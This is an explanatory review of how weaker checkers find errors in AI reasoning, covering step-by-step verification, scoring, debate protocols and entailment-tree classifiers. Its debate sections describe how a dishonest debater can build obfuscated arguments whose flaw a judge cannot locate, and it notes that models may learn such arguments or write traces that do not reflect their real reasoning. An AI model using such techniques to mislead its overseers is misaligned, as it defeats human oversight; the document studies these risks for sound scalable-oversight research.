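# How well weak verifiers find errors in step-by-step proofs and in free-form reasoning

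## Free-form reasoning, premise-conclusion steps and weak verifiers

Large language models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. A second model or a person can then check the reasoning for mistakes. This checker is often less capable at the task than the model that produced the reasoning, as when a small model checks a large one or a person checks a proof they could not have found. It is then called a *weak verifier*. Researchers have asked whether weak verifiers find errors more reliably when the reasoning is split into steps, each with its premises stated, than when it is written as continuous prose.

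Whether premise-conclusion steps help weak verifiers find errors matters for scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. If the steps help, people could keep a useful check on systems more capable than themselves by requiring reasoning in that form. Otherwise, the requirement adds work and may give people false confidence.

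Whether a verifier is weak depends on the reasoner it checks and the task. Someone who is a strong verifier of school arithmetic may be a weak verifier of olympiad proofs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, ran into this problem when they recruited experts with doctoral-level mathematics to mark errors in solutions written by models. The experts hesitated over competition problems when they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, the researchers discarded about 30% of the models' solutions because too few annotators agreed on where the error was. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) uses "weak" differently, to mean a check that uses few resources and helps to decide when to run a strong one. Such checks are often less capable too, but a very capable model that checks an answer only briefly uses few resources without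 being weak in the sense used here.

### Chains of thought and long traces

Language models' practice of writing out their reasoning goes back to chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before a question, each with its intermediate steps written in ordinary language. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The written steps are that two cans hold six balls, and five plus six is eleven. Large models then wrote their own steps and solved more problems.

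Readers could also inspect the steps. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers that LaMDA, a Google model, had given to school mathematics problems. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right apart from a small slip, such as a miscalculation or one missing step. The rest contained major errors of understanding or coherence. Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps even in solutions with correct final answers, in 3.5% of those to school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

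Reasoning models, which spread from late 2024, write far more than earlier models. Developers train them mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue that this leaves open how well a weaker model can follow the text. They gave two small models progressively longer portions of traces from 12 reasoning models and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked eleventh in how much they helped the small models. Helping a weak model finish a problem differs from helping it find a mistake, but the result is evidence against assuming that better reasoners write reasoning that is easier to follow.

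*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), an earlier experiment on school mathematics, reported a tension between a model's performance and the legibility of its solutions. To reduce this tension, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that a less capable verifier can check.

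Length alone makes a trace hard to check. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 traces from models of late 2024 and early 2025 and found a mean length of 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant. About 68% of the reflections, where a model stops to reconsider, were useless. In one experiment in *TRACE* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 2,773 tokens and 124 sentences. Models write longer traces for harder problems. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, gave models 21 kinds of logic puzzle, and GPT-5's mean output rose from about 4,150 tokens on the easiest level to about 19,860 on the hardest. Kimi K2 averaged about 61,300 tokens on the hardest level, roughly the length of a short book, and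 solved 1% of those puzzles.

A checker who reads such a trace judges the written argument, but a different process may have produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is about this problem. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison because the companies' interfaces return only summaries of the traces, so outsiders cannot read the full argument.

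### One argument in three forms

Reasoning can have more or less structure, and a small example shows what changes for the checker. Did Ruth have a chance to see a certain letter before it went to auction? Suppose that these facts are given:

- A. The letter lay on the reading table in the archive all Monday.
- B. Anyone who enters the archive walks past the reading table.
- C. Everyone who enters the archive signs the register at the front desk.
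- D. Ruth signed the register on Monday.
- E. The auction took place on Tuesday.

With no structure at all, the reasoning is a *free-form trace*: continuous text, often long, with no marked steps or stated premises. A model might write:

> The auction was on Tuesday, so did Ruth have a chance to see the letter before then? It lay on the reading table in the archive all Monday. Could she have seen a copy somewhere else? Nothing mentions a copy, so leave that. Anyone who enters the archive walks past the table, so whoever went in on Monday had a chance to see the letter. Everyone who enters signs the register at the front desk, and Ruth signed it on Monday, so she was in there that day. Wait, could someone have moved the letter? No, it lay there all Monday. So Ruth had a chance to see it on Monday, before the auction.

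The argument is invalid because Ruth's signature does not prove that she entered the archive. Everyone who enters signs the register, but other people may sign it too. To find the error in this version, a checker has to read ten sentences, four of which are irrelevant to the conclusion, and notice an inference that takes up half of one sentence. The "Wait" that looks like self-checking comes right after the mistake but concerns something else.

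Numbered steps strip the argument down to its conclusions:

1. Anyone who entered the archive on Monday had a chance to see the letter.
2. Ruth entered the archive on Monday.
3. Ruth had a chance to see the letter on Monday.
4. Ruth had a chance to see the letter before the auction.

Each claim is now separate, so a checker can say which one is wrong. But the claims no longer come with their grounds, so to judge step 2 the checker must search all five facts and step 1 for any that could support the claim, and then decide whether they do.

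Citing the premises removes that search. A *premise-conclusion step* is one inference written as a conclusion together with the statements from which it is drawn. In a notation that Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, introduced for this purpose, the argument about Ruth becomes:

A & B → 1; C & D → 2; 1 & 2 → 3; 3 & E → 4

To check step 2, the checker reads three short statements, C, D and the conclusion. With so little to read, the flaw is much easier to see, since C leads from entering to signing and the step needs to go from signing to entering. The links also show that the error affects steps 3 and 4, which depend on step 2, but not step 1.

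An argument of this shape is an *entailment tree*, a proof in ordinary language whose leaves are given facts and whose other nodes are conclusions drawn from the nodes below them. Dalvi and colleagues asked their annotators for conclusions that a person would typically infer, which is a looser standard than formal logic. Step 1 meets only the looser standard, because somebody might walk past a table with closed eyes. Their 1,840 trees answer school science questions, such as why astronauts need oxygen in their backpacks. The trees are small, with a mean of 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps, and each took about 20 minutes to write and review.

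When a conclusion supports several later steps, the tree becomes a directed acyclic graph, a network whose links never form a loop. *Danus* (2026) describes a system for research mathematics whose graph for one theorem includes 664 supporting facts, in chains up to 54 steps deep. The checker is given only the submitted text and the facts it cites.

Few models write in this form unprompted. *Premise extraction* is the attempt to find which earlier statements each step of a finished solution depends on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define a step's premises as a set of earlier statements that is enough for a checker to verify the step, but is no longer enough if any one of them is removed. Under this definition, steps 1 and 2 are the premises of step 3. Berdoz and colleagues apply a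 similar idea to long puzzle traces. They turn the traces into graphs of claims, and a program then tests the claims against the puzzle.

### What counts as an error

An argument can fail because a premise is false or because an inference is invalid. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) counts a tree as a valid chain of reasoning only if all its leaves, the starting premises, are true and every step is valid. Its example of a valid inference from a false premise is that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. In Ruth's case, the facts are true but the inference is bad.

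Mukherjee and colleagues also distinguish errors by where in a chain the fault arises. A *native error* is a fault in the step itself, such as a miscalculation or an invalid deduction. An *accumulation error* is a step that follows validly from its premises, at least one of which is wrong. In the argument about Ruth, step 2 is a native error. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 2 is unsound, so step 3 is an accumulation error, and step 4 inherits the fault from step 3. The final answer may still be true, and a checker who knew that Ruth was in the archive could easily accept the bad inference.

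Reasonable people disagree about whether a checker should mark steps 3 and 4 as wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid the dispute by using *first-error localization*, in which the checker names only the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none. For the argument about Ruth, the correct response is step 2, whatever one thinks of the later steps.

The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, a correct step or solution that the verifier marks as wrong. Premise links can cause false alarms as well as prevent them. Suppose the given facts also included a rule that only visitors to the archive sign the register, which would make step 2 sound. If the citation left out this rule, a checker who saw only C and D would still reject the step.

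### Scoring a checker

The checkers in this field are people or models, and the models are mainly of two kinds. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. A *critic model* is a general language model, prompted or trained to find errors and describe them in words. People and models can both do *whole-solution checking*, judging a complete solution in one pass, or *step-by-step checking*, with a separate query or decision for each step.

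Plain accuracy is a poor score for any of them, because it rewards a checker for guessing whichever verdict is more common. If 95 solutions in 100 are correct, a checker that approves everything is right 95% of the time and has found nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore measure two rates. One, *a*, is the share of faulty solutions whose first error the checker locates correctly. The other, *b*, is the share of correct solutions that it passes. *Localization F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

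F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Take 20 solutions, ten faulty and ten correct, and four invented checkers.

| Checker | First errors located | Correct solutions passed | Plain accuracy | Localization F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 65% | 0.65 |
| Lenient | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 65% | 0.55 |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Always blames step 1 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10% | 0 |

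The lenient checker scores 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 0.55. The checker that approves everything has *a* = 0, so it scores zero however many correct solutions it passes. A checker that rejects everything also scores zero, because *b* = 0.

A checker gets credit for finding an error only if it identifies the right step, so one that detects an error in the argument about Ruth but places it at step 3 gets no credit. The score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker tends to make. A checker that located nine first errors but passed only four correct solutions would tie with the lenient one, although the two would be very different to use. Other researchers use the name F1 for different scores. He et al. ask for every faulty section of a long trace and average an F1 over traces, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Zheng et al.

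### Four things that change together

Suppose a small model reads the free-form version of Ruth's argument, answers one question about whether it is correct, and misses the error. The same model then checks the version with cited premises one step at a time and catches the error. At least four things differ between the two tests, so "structure" alone may not explain the improvement.

1. Step boundaries. Somebody has decided where one inference ends and the next begins.
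2. Premise links. The checker no longer has to work out that step 2 rests on C and D.
3. The amount of context shown. For step 2 the checker reads two facts, without the rest of the argument.
4. The number of verifier queries. Four questions have replaced one, which buys more computation and also gives the checker more occasions for a false alarm.

Each of these could help or hurt independently of the others. For example, an experimenter could print the premise links and still show the whole argument, or ask four separate questions about the unstructured text. Experimenters also partly decide where steps begin and end. Zheng and colleagues had another model re-divide the solutions they collected because the original models had split them so unevenly, and He and colleagues used GPT-4 to group the steps of long traces into sections.

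Published methods combine the four in different ways. In the comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, the baseline checker already takes one step at a time but reads the question and all the earlier steps, whereas the premise-based checker tests a step's logic against its cited premises alone. The boundaries stay fixed, but the links and context change together, and so does the number of queries, because the premise-based method uses separate queries for calculation and logic. *VeryTrace* (2026) also gives the checker the name of the inference rule meant to connect the premises to the claim, so a gain from its format could come from naming the rule.

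## What theory predicts about checking step by step

Checking each step separately gives a verifier more chances to catch an error and more chances to raise a false alarm. To see how these balance, suppose a checker reads a solution of *n* steps in order and stops at the first step it marks as wrong. It marks a wrong step with probability *d*, its detection rate, and a correct step with probability *f*, its false-alarm rate. Assume also that its judgments are independent.

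A correct solution passes only if the checker raises no false alarm at any of its *n* steps. To locate a first error at step *k*, the checker must let through the *k* − 1 correct steps before it and then catch the error. This gives two formulas:

Share of correct solutions passed = (1 − f)ⁿ

Share of errors at step k located = d(1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹

A checker with *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.03 passes 74% of correct ten-step solutions and locates 71% of errors that occur at step 5, for a localization F1 of 0.72. With fifty steps and the error at step 25, it passes 22% and locates 39%, and F1 drops to 0.28. The checker judges each step as well as before, but a longer solution gives it more chances to flag a correct step by mistake.

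A whole-solution judge that locates 45% of errors and passes 92% of correct solutions has an F1 of 0.60. The step checker scores much higher than this at 10 steps, about the same at 18 and much lower at 50. The table adds variations on the step checker, again with the error at step 5 of 10 or step 25 of 50.

| Checker | *d* | *f* | F1, 10 steps | F1, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step checker | 80% | 3% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
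| Perfect detection | 100% | 3% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Half the false alarms | 80% | 1.5% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Slower to object | 50% | 0.5% | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Majority of three independent checks | 89.6% | 0.26% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Whole-solution judge, held fixed | – | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Perfect detection helps as much as halving the false alarms when a solution has ten steps, but hardly at all when it has fifty. To keep the pass rate at 74% over fifty steps, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. Whether step-by-step checking is useful on long solutions therefore depends heavily on the rates real checkers achieve.

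The comparison favors the whole-solution judge because it holds the judge's rates constant as solutions get longer. A fifty-step solution has five times as many inferences to examine, and places where the error could be, as a ten-step one. If the judge passes 92% of correct solutions at both lengths, its implied false-alarm rate per step falls from 0.83% to 0.17%. Skimming could produce that drop, but a judge that skims will locate fewer errors. Even so, with the pass rate still at 92%, its location rate would have to fall from 45% to 16% before the step checker matched it at fifty steps.

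F1 also doesn't show how rarely the step checker passes a flawed solution. A fifty-step solution with one wrong step passes only if the checker misses the error and raises no false alarm on the other 49 steps, which happens 4.5% of the time. Someone who mainly wants to keep out flawed solutions, and has plenty to choose from, might accept this checker even though it rejects 78% of the correct ones.

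### Correlated mistakes, repeated checks and thresholds

Independence is a strong assumption. A checker that misreads some notation will probably raise several false alarms in one solution and none in the next. Suppose it raises no false alarms in nine solutions out of ten and marks 30% of the correct steps in the tenth. Its average rate is still 3%, but it now passes 90% of correct fifty-step solutions, and F1 rises to 0.80. When false alarms cluster like this, long solutions are much less of a problem than the formulas imply.

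Correlated errors between the checker and the reasoner are more worrying. If both learned from similar text, the checker may accept the same faulty inferences that the reasoner makes. It would then catch a smaller share of the reasoner's own errors than of errors planted by a researcher.

Repeated sampling, which means asking the checker the same question several times and taking the majority answer, achieves the large gains in the table only if the repeats are independent. If the checker rejects the same 1.5% of correct steps every time and makes its other false alarms at random, voting removes only the random ones. The checker will then pass at most 47% of correct fifty-step solutions, however many times it votes.

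A fair comparison would also let the whole-solution judge vote, by answering repeatedly and taking its most common answer, since the step checker uses up to fifty queries. With enough votes, a judge that names the right step in 45% of its attempts at a given solution, and spreads the rest over other steps, will find the error. But if it answers "no error" in 50% of its attempts, voting will make it miss the error almost every time.

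A checker that gives scores objects when a step's score crosses a threshold. Moving the threshold raises or lowers detection and false alarms together, and the best setting depends on the length of the solution. The checker in the table that is slower to object does worse than the original at ten steps but twice as well at fifty. A threshold tuned on short solutions can therefore be badly wrong for long ones. A related problem arises when a system combines the scores of many steps into one score for a proof tree.

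### What a learned step verifier can guarantee

These calculations treat a verifier's error rates as fixed. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that learns from its mistakes. The verifier reads a solution in growing prefixes, first the problem and step 1, then the problem and steps 1 and 2, and so on. Each time, it decides whether the newest step is valid, assuming that the earlier ones are. It reports the first step it rejects as the location of the error. An expert then reveals the true location, and the verifier adjusts.

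A *soundness mistake* is placing the first error too late or missing it altogether. A *completeness mistake* is placing it too early, which is a false alarm. Avoiding all soundness mistakes can lead to many false alarms. Suppose the verifier starts with 1,000 candidate rules for judging steps, one of which is always right. If it follows the majority of the remaining rules, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining rule rejects it. Each false alarm may then eliminate only one rule, so in the worst case the verifier makes 999 mistakes.

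In that worst case, each rule rejects only one step, and no two rules reject the same one. Allowing one soundness mistake cuts the total number of mistakes from 999 to one, because the verifier can accept every step until it accepts the bad one, which reveals the correct rule. Other problems, such as river-crossing puzzles, don't involve this trade-off. In those puzzles, the verifier has to learn which moves are legal, and it can avoid every soundness mistake without making more mistakes overall.

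The limit of nine mistakes doesn't depend on how long the solutions are, although totals can grow with length if every step needs its own rule. This is very different from the compounding above because it assumes that a perfect rule is among the candidates. That is a strong assumption for a weak verifier. If the verifier can't represent the right rule, its error rates never reach zero, and long solutions remain a problem.

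Balcan and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, learning to locate the first error in a complete solution has the same limits on mistakes as learning to judge the last step of a correct prefix. So in this theory, splitting the check into separate queries doesn't reduce mistakes. Any benefit must come from constraints that the theory leaves out, such as how much text a small model can follow at once.

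In their main application, the verifier checks steps while a model is still writing the solution. If the model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct, it would complete a correct 20-step solution on its own about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier rejects bad steps and the model can try each step up to twelve times, the chance of a complete correct solution is at least 95%. A false alarm here often means only that the model has to try again, whereas a false alarm in checking a finished proof means the whole solution is rejected.

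With a learned verifier, the system either produces a solution or answers "I don't know". The guarantee covers new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. With high probability over the training, the rate of wrong solutions stays within a limit that depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, and is zero if the verifier makes none. Completeness mistakes and problems on which the model rarely finds a correct next step both raise the limit on "I don't know" answers.

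False alarms can do harm, though. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which the model proposes ordinary steps until the verifier rejects a correct one. The model then often proposes one particular bad step. A verifier trained only on records of a perfect checker would almost never have seen that step, because a perfect checker never rejects a correct one. The case is artificial, but models do respond to feedback, and error rates measured on a fixed set of solutions wouldn't reflect this effect.

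### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger verifier

A false alarm does less damage if a stronger verifier reviews it. In the fifty-step example, a weak checker that read to the end would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms per correct solution. A strong verifier could review only the marked steps, typically one or two instead of fifty. If the strong verifier made no mistakes, the pair would pass every correct solution and locate 80% of errors at any length, for an F1 of 0.89. The pair would still miss the errors that the weak checker did not mark.

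*When to Trust the Cheap Check* sets out a general policy for this division of labor. The weak check gives each response a score *w* between 0 and 1, and the policy uses the score to accept the response, reject it or pass it to the strong verifier. Suppose the scores are *calibrated*, so that 70% of responses with a score of 0.7 are correct, and the penalty is 1 for a strong check, 20 for a wrong acceptance and 4 for a wrong rejection. Accepting has an expected penalty of 20(1 − *w*) and rejecting 4*w*. The policy with the lowest expected penalty rejects below 0.25, accepts above 0.95 and sends everything in between to the strong verifier. The paper proves that, with calibrated scores, some policy with two thresholds is always optimal.

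A useful check is not only calibrated but also *sharp*, which means that many of its scores are close to 0 or 1. If 60% of responses are correct, a check that scores every response at 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

Because real scores may not be calibrated, the paper's algorithm adjusts its thresholds whenever it uses the strong verifier. It also sends the strong verifier a random sample of the high-confidence cases. Without these spot checks, the system could keep accepting wrong responses undetected. The algorithm keeps the share of wrong responses it accepts and the share of correct ones it rejects near chosen targets. This guarantee holds for any sequence of problems and any weak check, within a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate.

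In a Sudoku test, the policy judged each proposed digit and solved 43.1% of puzzles with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. Using the strong verifier on every digit solved 44.2% with 5.32 strong checks, and using the weak check alone solved 33.6%. The policy reduced strong checks by less on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, where it judged complete solutions. There it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while the strong verifier alone reached 63.5% with 2.8.

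The guarantee is an average over all cases, so a policy could meet a target of 15% wrong acceptances while accepting very few wrong short solutions and many wrong long ones. The guarantee also requires a strong verifier, which may not exist for reasoning that is beyond every available checker.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the cases so far, a checker that reached the faulty step had a fair chance of recognizing the fault. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments where this was not true. They were testing debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a less capable judge. The debaters break their arguments into smaller claims and pursue one of them until the judge can decide it. In these tests, people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning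 and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were weak verifiers by design.

The *obfuscated-arguments problem* is that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where. For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography, has smaller prime factors, but nobody knew what they were. The dishonest debater claims that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number.

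Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe in logic. Write ⇒ for "if … then", and suppose that the debater wants to prove a false claim F. They pick unrelated statements A, B and C, each of which is 50% likely to be true, and assert four things:

1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
3. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
4. (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1 and 2 give A, and claims 3 and 4 give A ⇒ F, so F follows. Every inference is valid and every premise is stated, but exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can keep splitting each claim in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting in all, the entailment tree has 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false. A checker who gave each leaf a 99.9% chance of being true would be well calibrated but no closer to finding the false one.

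An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one. Both can have many claims that all have to hold, and an opponent who insists that one of them must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. That is possible if the argument is small or can survive a few false claims. For example, if an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its claims are false, 30 random checks of a failed argument will find a false claim about 96% of the time, however long the argument is.

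A model trained to persuade a judge might learn to write obfuscated arguments. An ordinary slip, like the inference from Ruth's signature in the archive example, isn't hidden in this way. The evidence that flaws in obfuscated arguments are hard to find comes from a small number of physics debates. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

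### The reply from prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and it earns a reward for getting the direction right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judges a small question directly.

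Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error is at most 0.01. Since the prover's reward is proportional to the error, it gains almost nothing by obfuscating, and the estimator doesn't have to find the false subclaim.

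Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover strategy, there is an estimator that can compete with it using a limited amount of extra computation. That computation grows very fast with the number of subclaims per round, by a factor of about 32,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so the result is practical only when claims are split into few subclaims. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so training would have to find it some other way, and the theory requires the estimator to adapt to the prover's current strategy during training. The guarantee is that, on average over many questions, the rewards favor a prover that answers correctly, but the judge may still get a particular debate wrong.

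To win, an honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it raises, and its argument must be *stable*, because the estimator can cast slight doubt on many subclaims of an honest argument too. An argument is stable with constant ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. (A version dated July 2026 corrects a faulty definition of stability that made the main theorem in an earlier preprint wrong.) The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, the claim has ρ = 4, and a few bad studies won't overturn it.

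A proof in which every step must hold is much more fragile. With fifty such steps, ρ is 50, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion. Fragile arguments also require more training, because the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With four rounds, ρ = 4 requires about 256 debates. If each round has ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10 and training requires about 10,000 debates, which is no better than picking subclaims at random.

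If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting incorrect ones, but it means the reply to obfuscation works best for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence and may not help with long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

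## Small classifiers scoring single inferences in entailment trees

Systems that build entailment trees leave the argument in ordinary language and use a trained model to score each inference, whereas Lean can check a proof only after someone has translated it into formal language. These systems existed by 2022, about two years before long reasoning traces became common.

Much of the training data came from EntailmentBank, a collection of entailment trees about school science by Dalvi and colleagues. It contains 5,881 steps, but half the trees have just one or two steps, and the longest has 17. The facts at the leaves come from a science corpus or from the annotators, and are assumed to be true. In the version of the task most relevant here, a system receives a statement to prove and 25 facts, some of them irrelevant, and has to build the tree.

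### Training a classifier to judge one step

A language model given the statement it has to prove tends to write steps that lead to that statement, whether or not they follow from their premises. One early system had to prove that the next new moon would occur on June 30. From two general facts about the moon's phases, it concluded that the new moon would come 28 days after June 2, although neither fact mentions June. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) presents NLProofS, a system designed to prevent such errors. One language model, T5, proposes steps, and a second, RoBERTa, gives each step a validity score between 0 and 1. RoBERTa's input is only the step's premises, in random order, and its conclusion. Process reward models, by contrast, normally score a step based on the whole solution up to that point.

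To train RoBERTa for this job, the researchers needed both valid and invalid steps. The trees in EntailmentBank supplied the valid ones. A program made the invalid ones by altering valid steps in one of three ways:

- It deleted some of the premises.
- It swapped one premise for an irrelevant fact with similar wording.
- It replaced the conclusion with a copy of one premise.

A step that only copies a premise is valid but useless, and earlier systems often produced such steps. For RuleTaker, an artificial dataset of simple rules and facts, the program negated conclusions instead of copying premises.

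Deleting a premise can produce the mistake in the argument about Ruth, if the deleted premise is the rule that only visitors sign the register. But if the program deletes a premise that the step didn't need, it labels a valid step as invalid. The altered steps also may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

### From step scores to a tree score

NLProofS gives every supplied fact a score of 1. A conclusion *u* drawn from premises *v*₁ to *v*ₗ then takes the lowest score among the step itself and its premises:

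score(u) = min(step score, score(v₁), …, score(vₗ))

The table applies this rule to the first three steps about Ruth, using invented step scores. The last column multiplies the scores instead.

| Conclusion | Step score | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anyone who entered on Monday had a chance to see the letter | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. Ruth entered on Monday | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
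| 3. Ruth had a chance to see the letter on Monday | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The tree's score is that of its final conclusion, so one low-scoring step gives the whole tree a low score. The minimum and the product of the step scores are nearly equal here, but they diverge on long trees. For fifty steps that each score 0.98, the minimum is 0.98 and the product is 0.36. If each score were the true probability that its step is valid, the product would be the probability that the whole tree is valid when errors are independent. The minimum would be the highest that probability could be, whether or not errors are independent.

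Scoring a tree by its lowest step score doesn't stop false alarms from compounding. The tree clears a threshold only if every step does, so if false alarms are independent and occur at rate *f* per step, a correct tree with *n* steps still passes with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

NLProofS scores each step by averaging RoBERTa's score with the probability T5 assigned to the step when proposing it, so the score is not independent of the model that proposed the step. The system then searches for better trees, replacing the derivation of a conclusion whenever it finds one with a higher score. This search also favors invalid steps that the classifier overrates.

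### Separate scores for premises and inferences

NLProofS can give its leaves a score of 1 because it is given the facts. Entailer, by Tafjord and colleagues, has to write its own premises, so it needs one score for whether a statement is true and another for whether the premises entail the conclusion. In Entailer's example about the rabbit with six legs, the inference is valid, so an entailment score alone would not flag the argument. Another of its arguments concludes that new leaves begin to grow in fall, from the premises that old leaves begin to fall then and that new leaves begin to grow. Both premises are reasonable, so only the entailment score can detect the error.

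Entailer combines the scores by multiplication:

proof score = (product of the premises' scores) × (entailment score)

A statement's overall score is the higher of its proof score and its direct score, which the model gives when asked whether the statement is true. Suppose the direct score for "a suit of armor conducts electricity" is 0.60. The model generates the premises that a suit of armor is made of metal (0.98) and that metals conduct electricity (0.99), and scores the inference 0.97. The proof score is 0.94, so Entailer keeps the proof. It can then split each premise the same way, stopping when splitting no longer raises the score. In the rabbit example, a score of 0.02 for "animals have six legs" would lower the proof score to about 0.02, however good the inference.

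Entailer learned from more realistic mistakes than NLProofS did. Tafjord and colleagues had an early version argue for wrong answers to school science questions, and crowdworkers judged 3,673 of these one-step arguments. The workers marked whether each premise was true and, separately, whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true. Three people judged each argument, and three more joined if there was no majority. About 8% of the inferences still had no majority.

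Entailer uses a single 11-billion-parameter model to write premises and give both scores, so the model is checking its own work rather than being checked by a weaker verifier. If the model holds a false belief, it may write that belief as a premise and then score it as true. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the model's direct answer was right. False beliefs caused 33% of the errors, faulty reasoning caused 47%, and the rest came from flawed questions. The faulty reasoning included arguments with the same form as the one about Ruth, which the entailment score failed to filter out. One argument concluded that cooking requires building a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can provide heat.

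### What the classifier adds

Removing RoBERTa's score from NLProofS makes little difference on EntailmentBank. The share of trees that match the human-written tree in every respect falls from 33.3% to 31.9%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Removing T5's score lowers the share more, to 29.7%. But on RuleTaker, removing RoBERTa's score lowers the share of correct answers from 99.3% to 67.0%.

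Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the two tasks require. Every statement to prove in EntailmentBank is true, so a system can do well there without rejecting anything. RuleTaker also includes statements that are false or that the facts neither prove nor disprove, and a system must give low scores to any proofs of them. T5 was trained only on valid steps, so its probabilities don't reliably indicate whether a proof is bad. Checking other people's reasoning is closer to the RuleTaker task, but RuleTaker's sentences come from templates and are much easier to judge than ordinary prose.

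The EntailmentBank figure may also understate how much the classifier helps, because the automatic score marks a valid tree as wrong if its structure differs from the reference. When Dalvi and colleagues checked 50 of their own system's trees by hand, they judged 58% valid, compared with about 35% under the automatic score. Yang and colleagues therefore checked 100 steps from each of three systems by hand, and judged 77% valid for the full NLProofS, 65% for a version without the search or the classifier, and 43% for the earlier system that had produced the June date. The 12-point gap between the first two is encouraging, but with only 100 steps from each system, it could be due to chance.

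Entailer's proofs showed its reasoning but did not make its answers more accurate. On one science test, the system got 75.2% of the questions right both when it chose the answer with the best proof and when the model scored the answers directly.

### How far people agree that a step is valid

EntailmentBank defines a valid inference as one that a person would typically make, and people differ about what that includes. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) compared agreement in three datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.34 for labels on steps generated by Entailer and 0.31 for a similar set from GPT-3.

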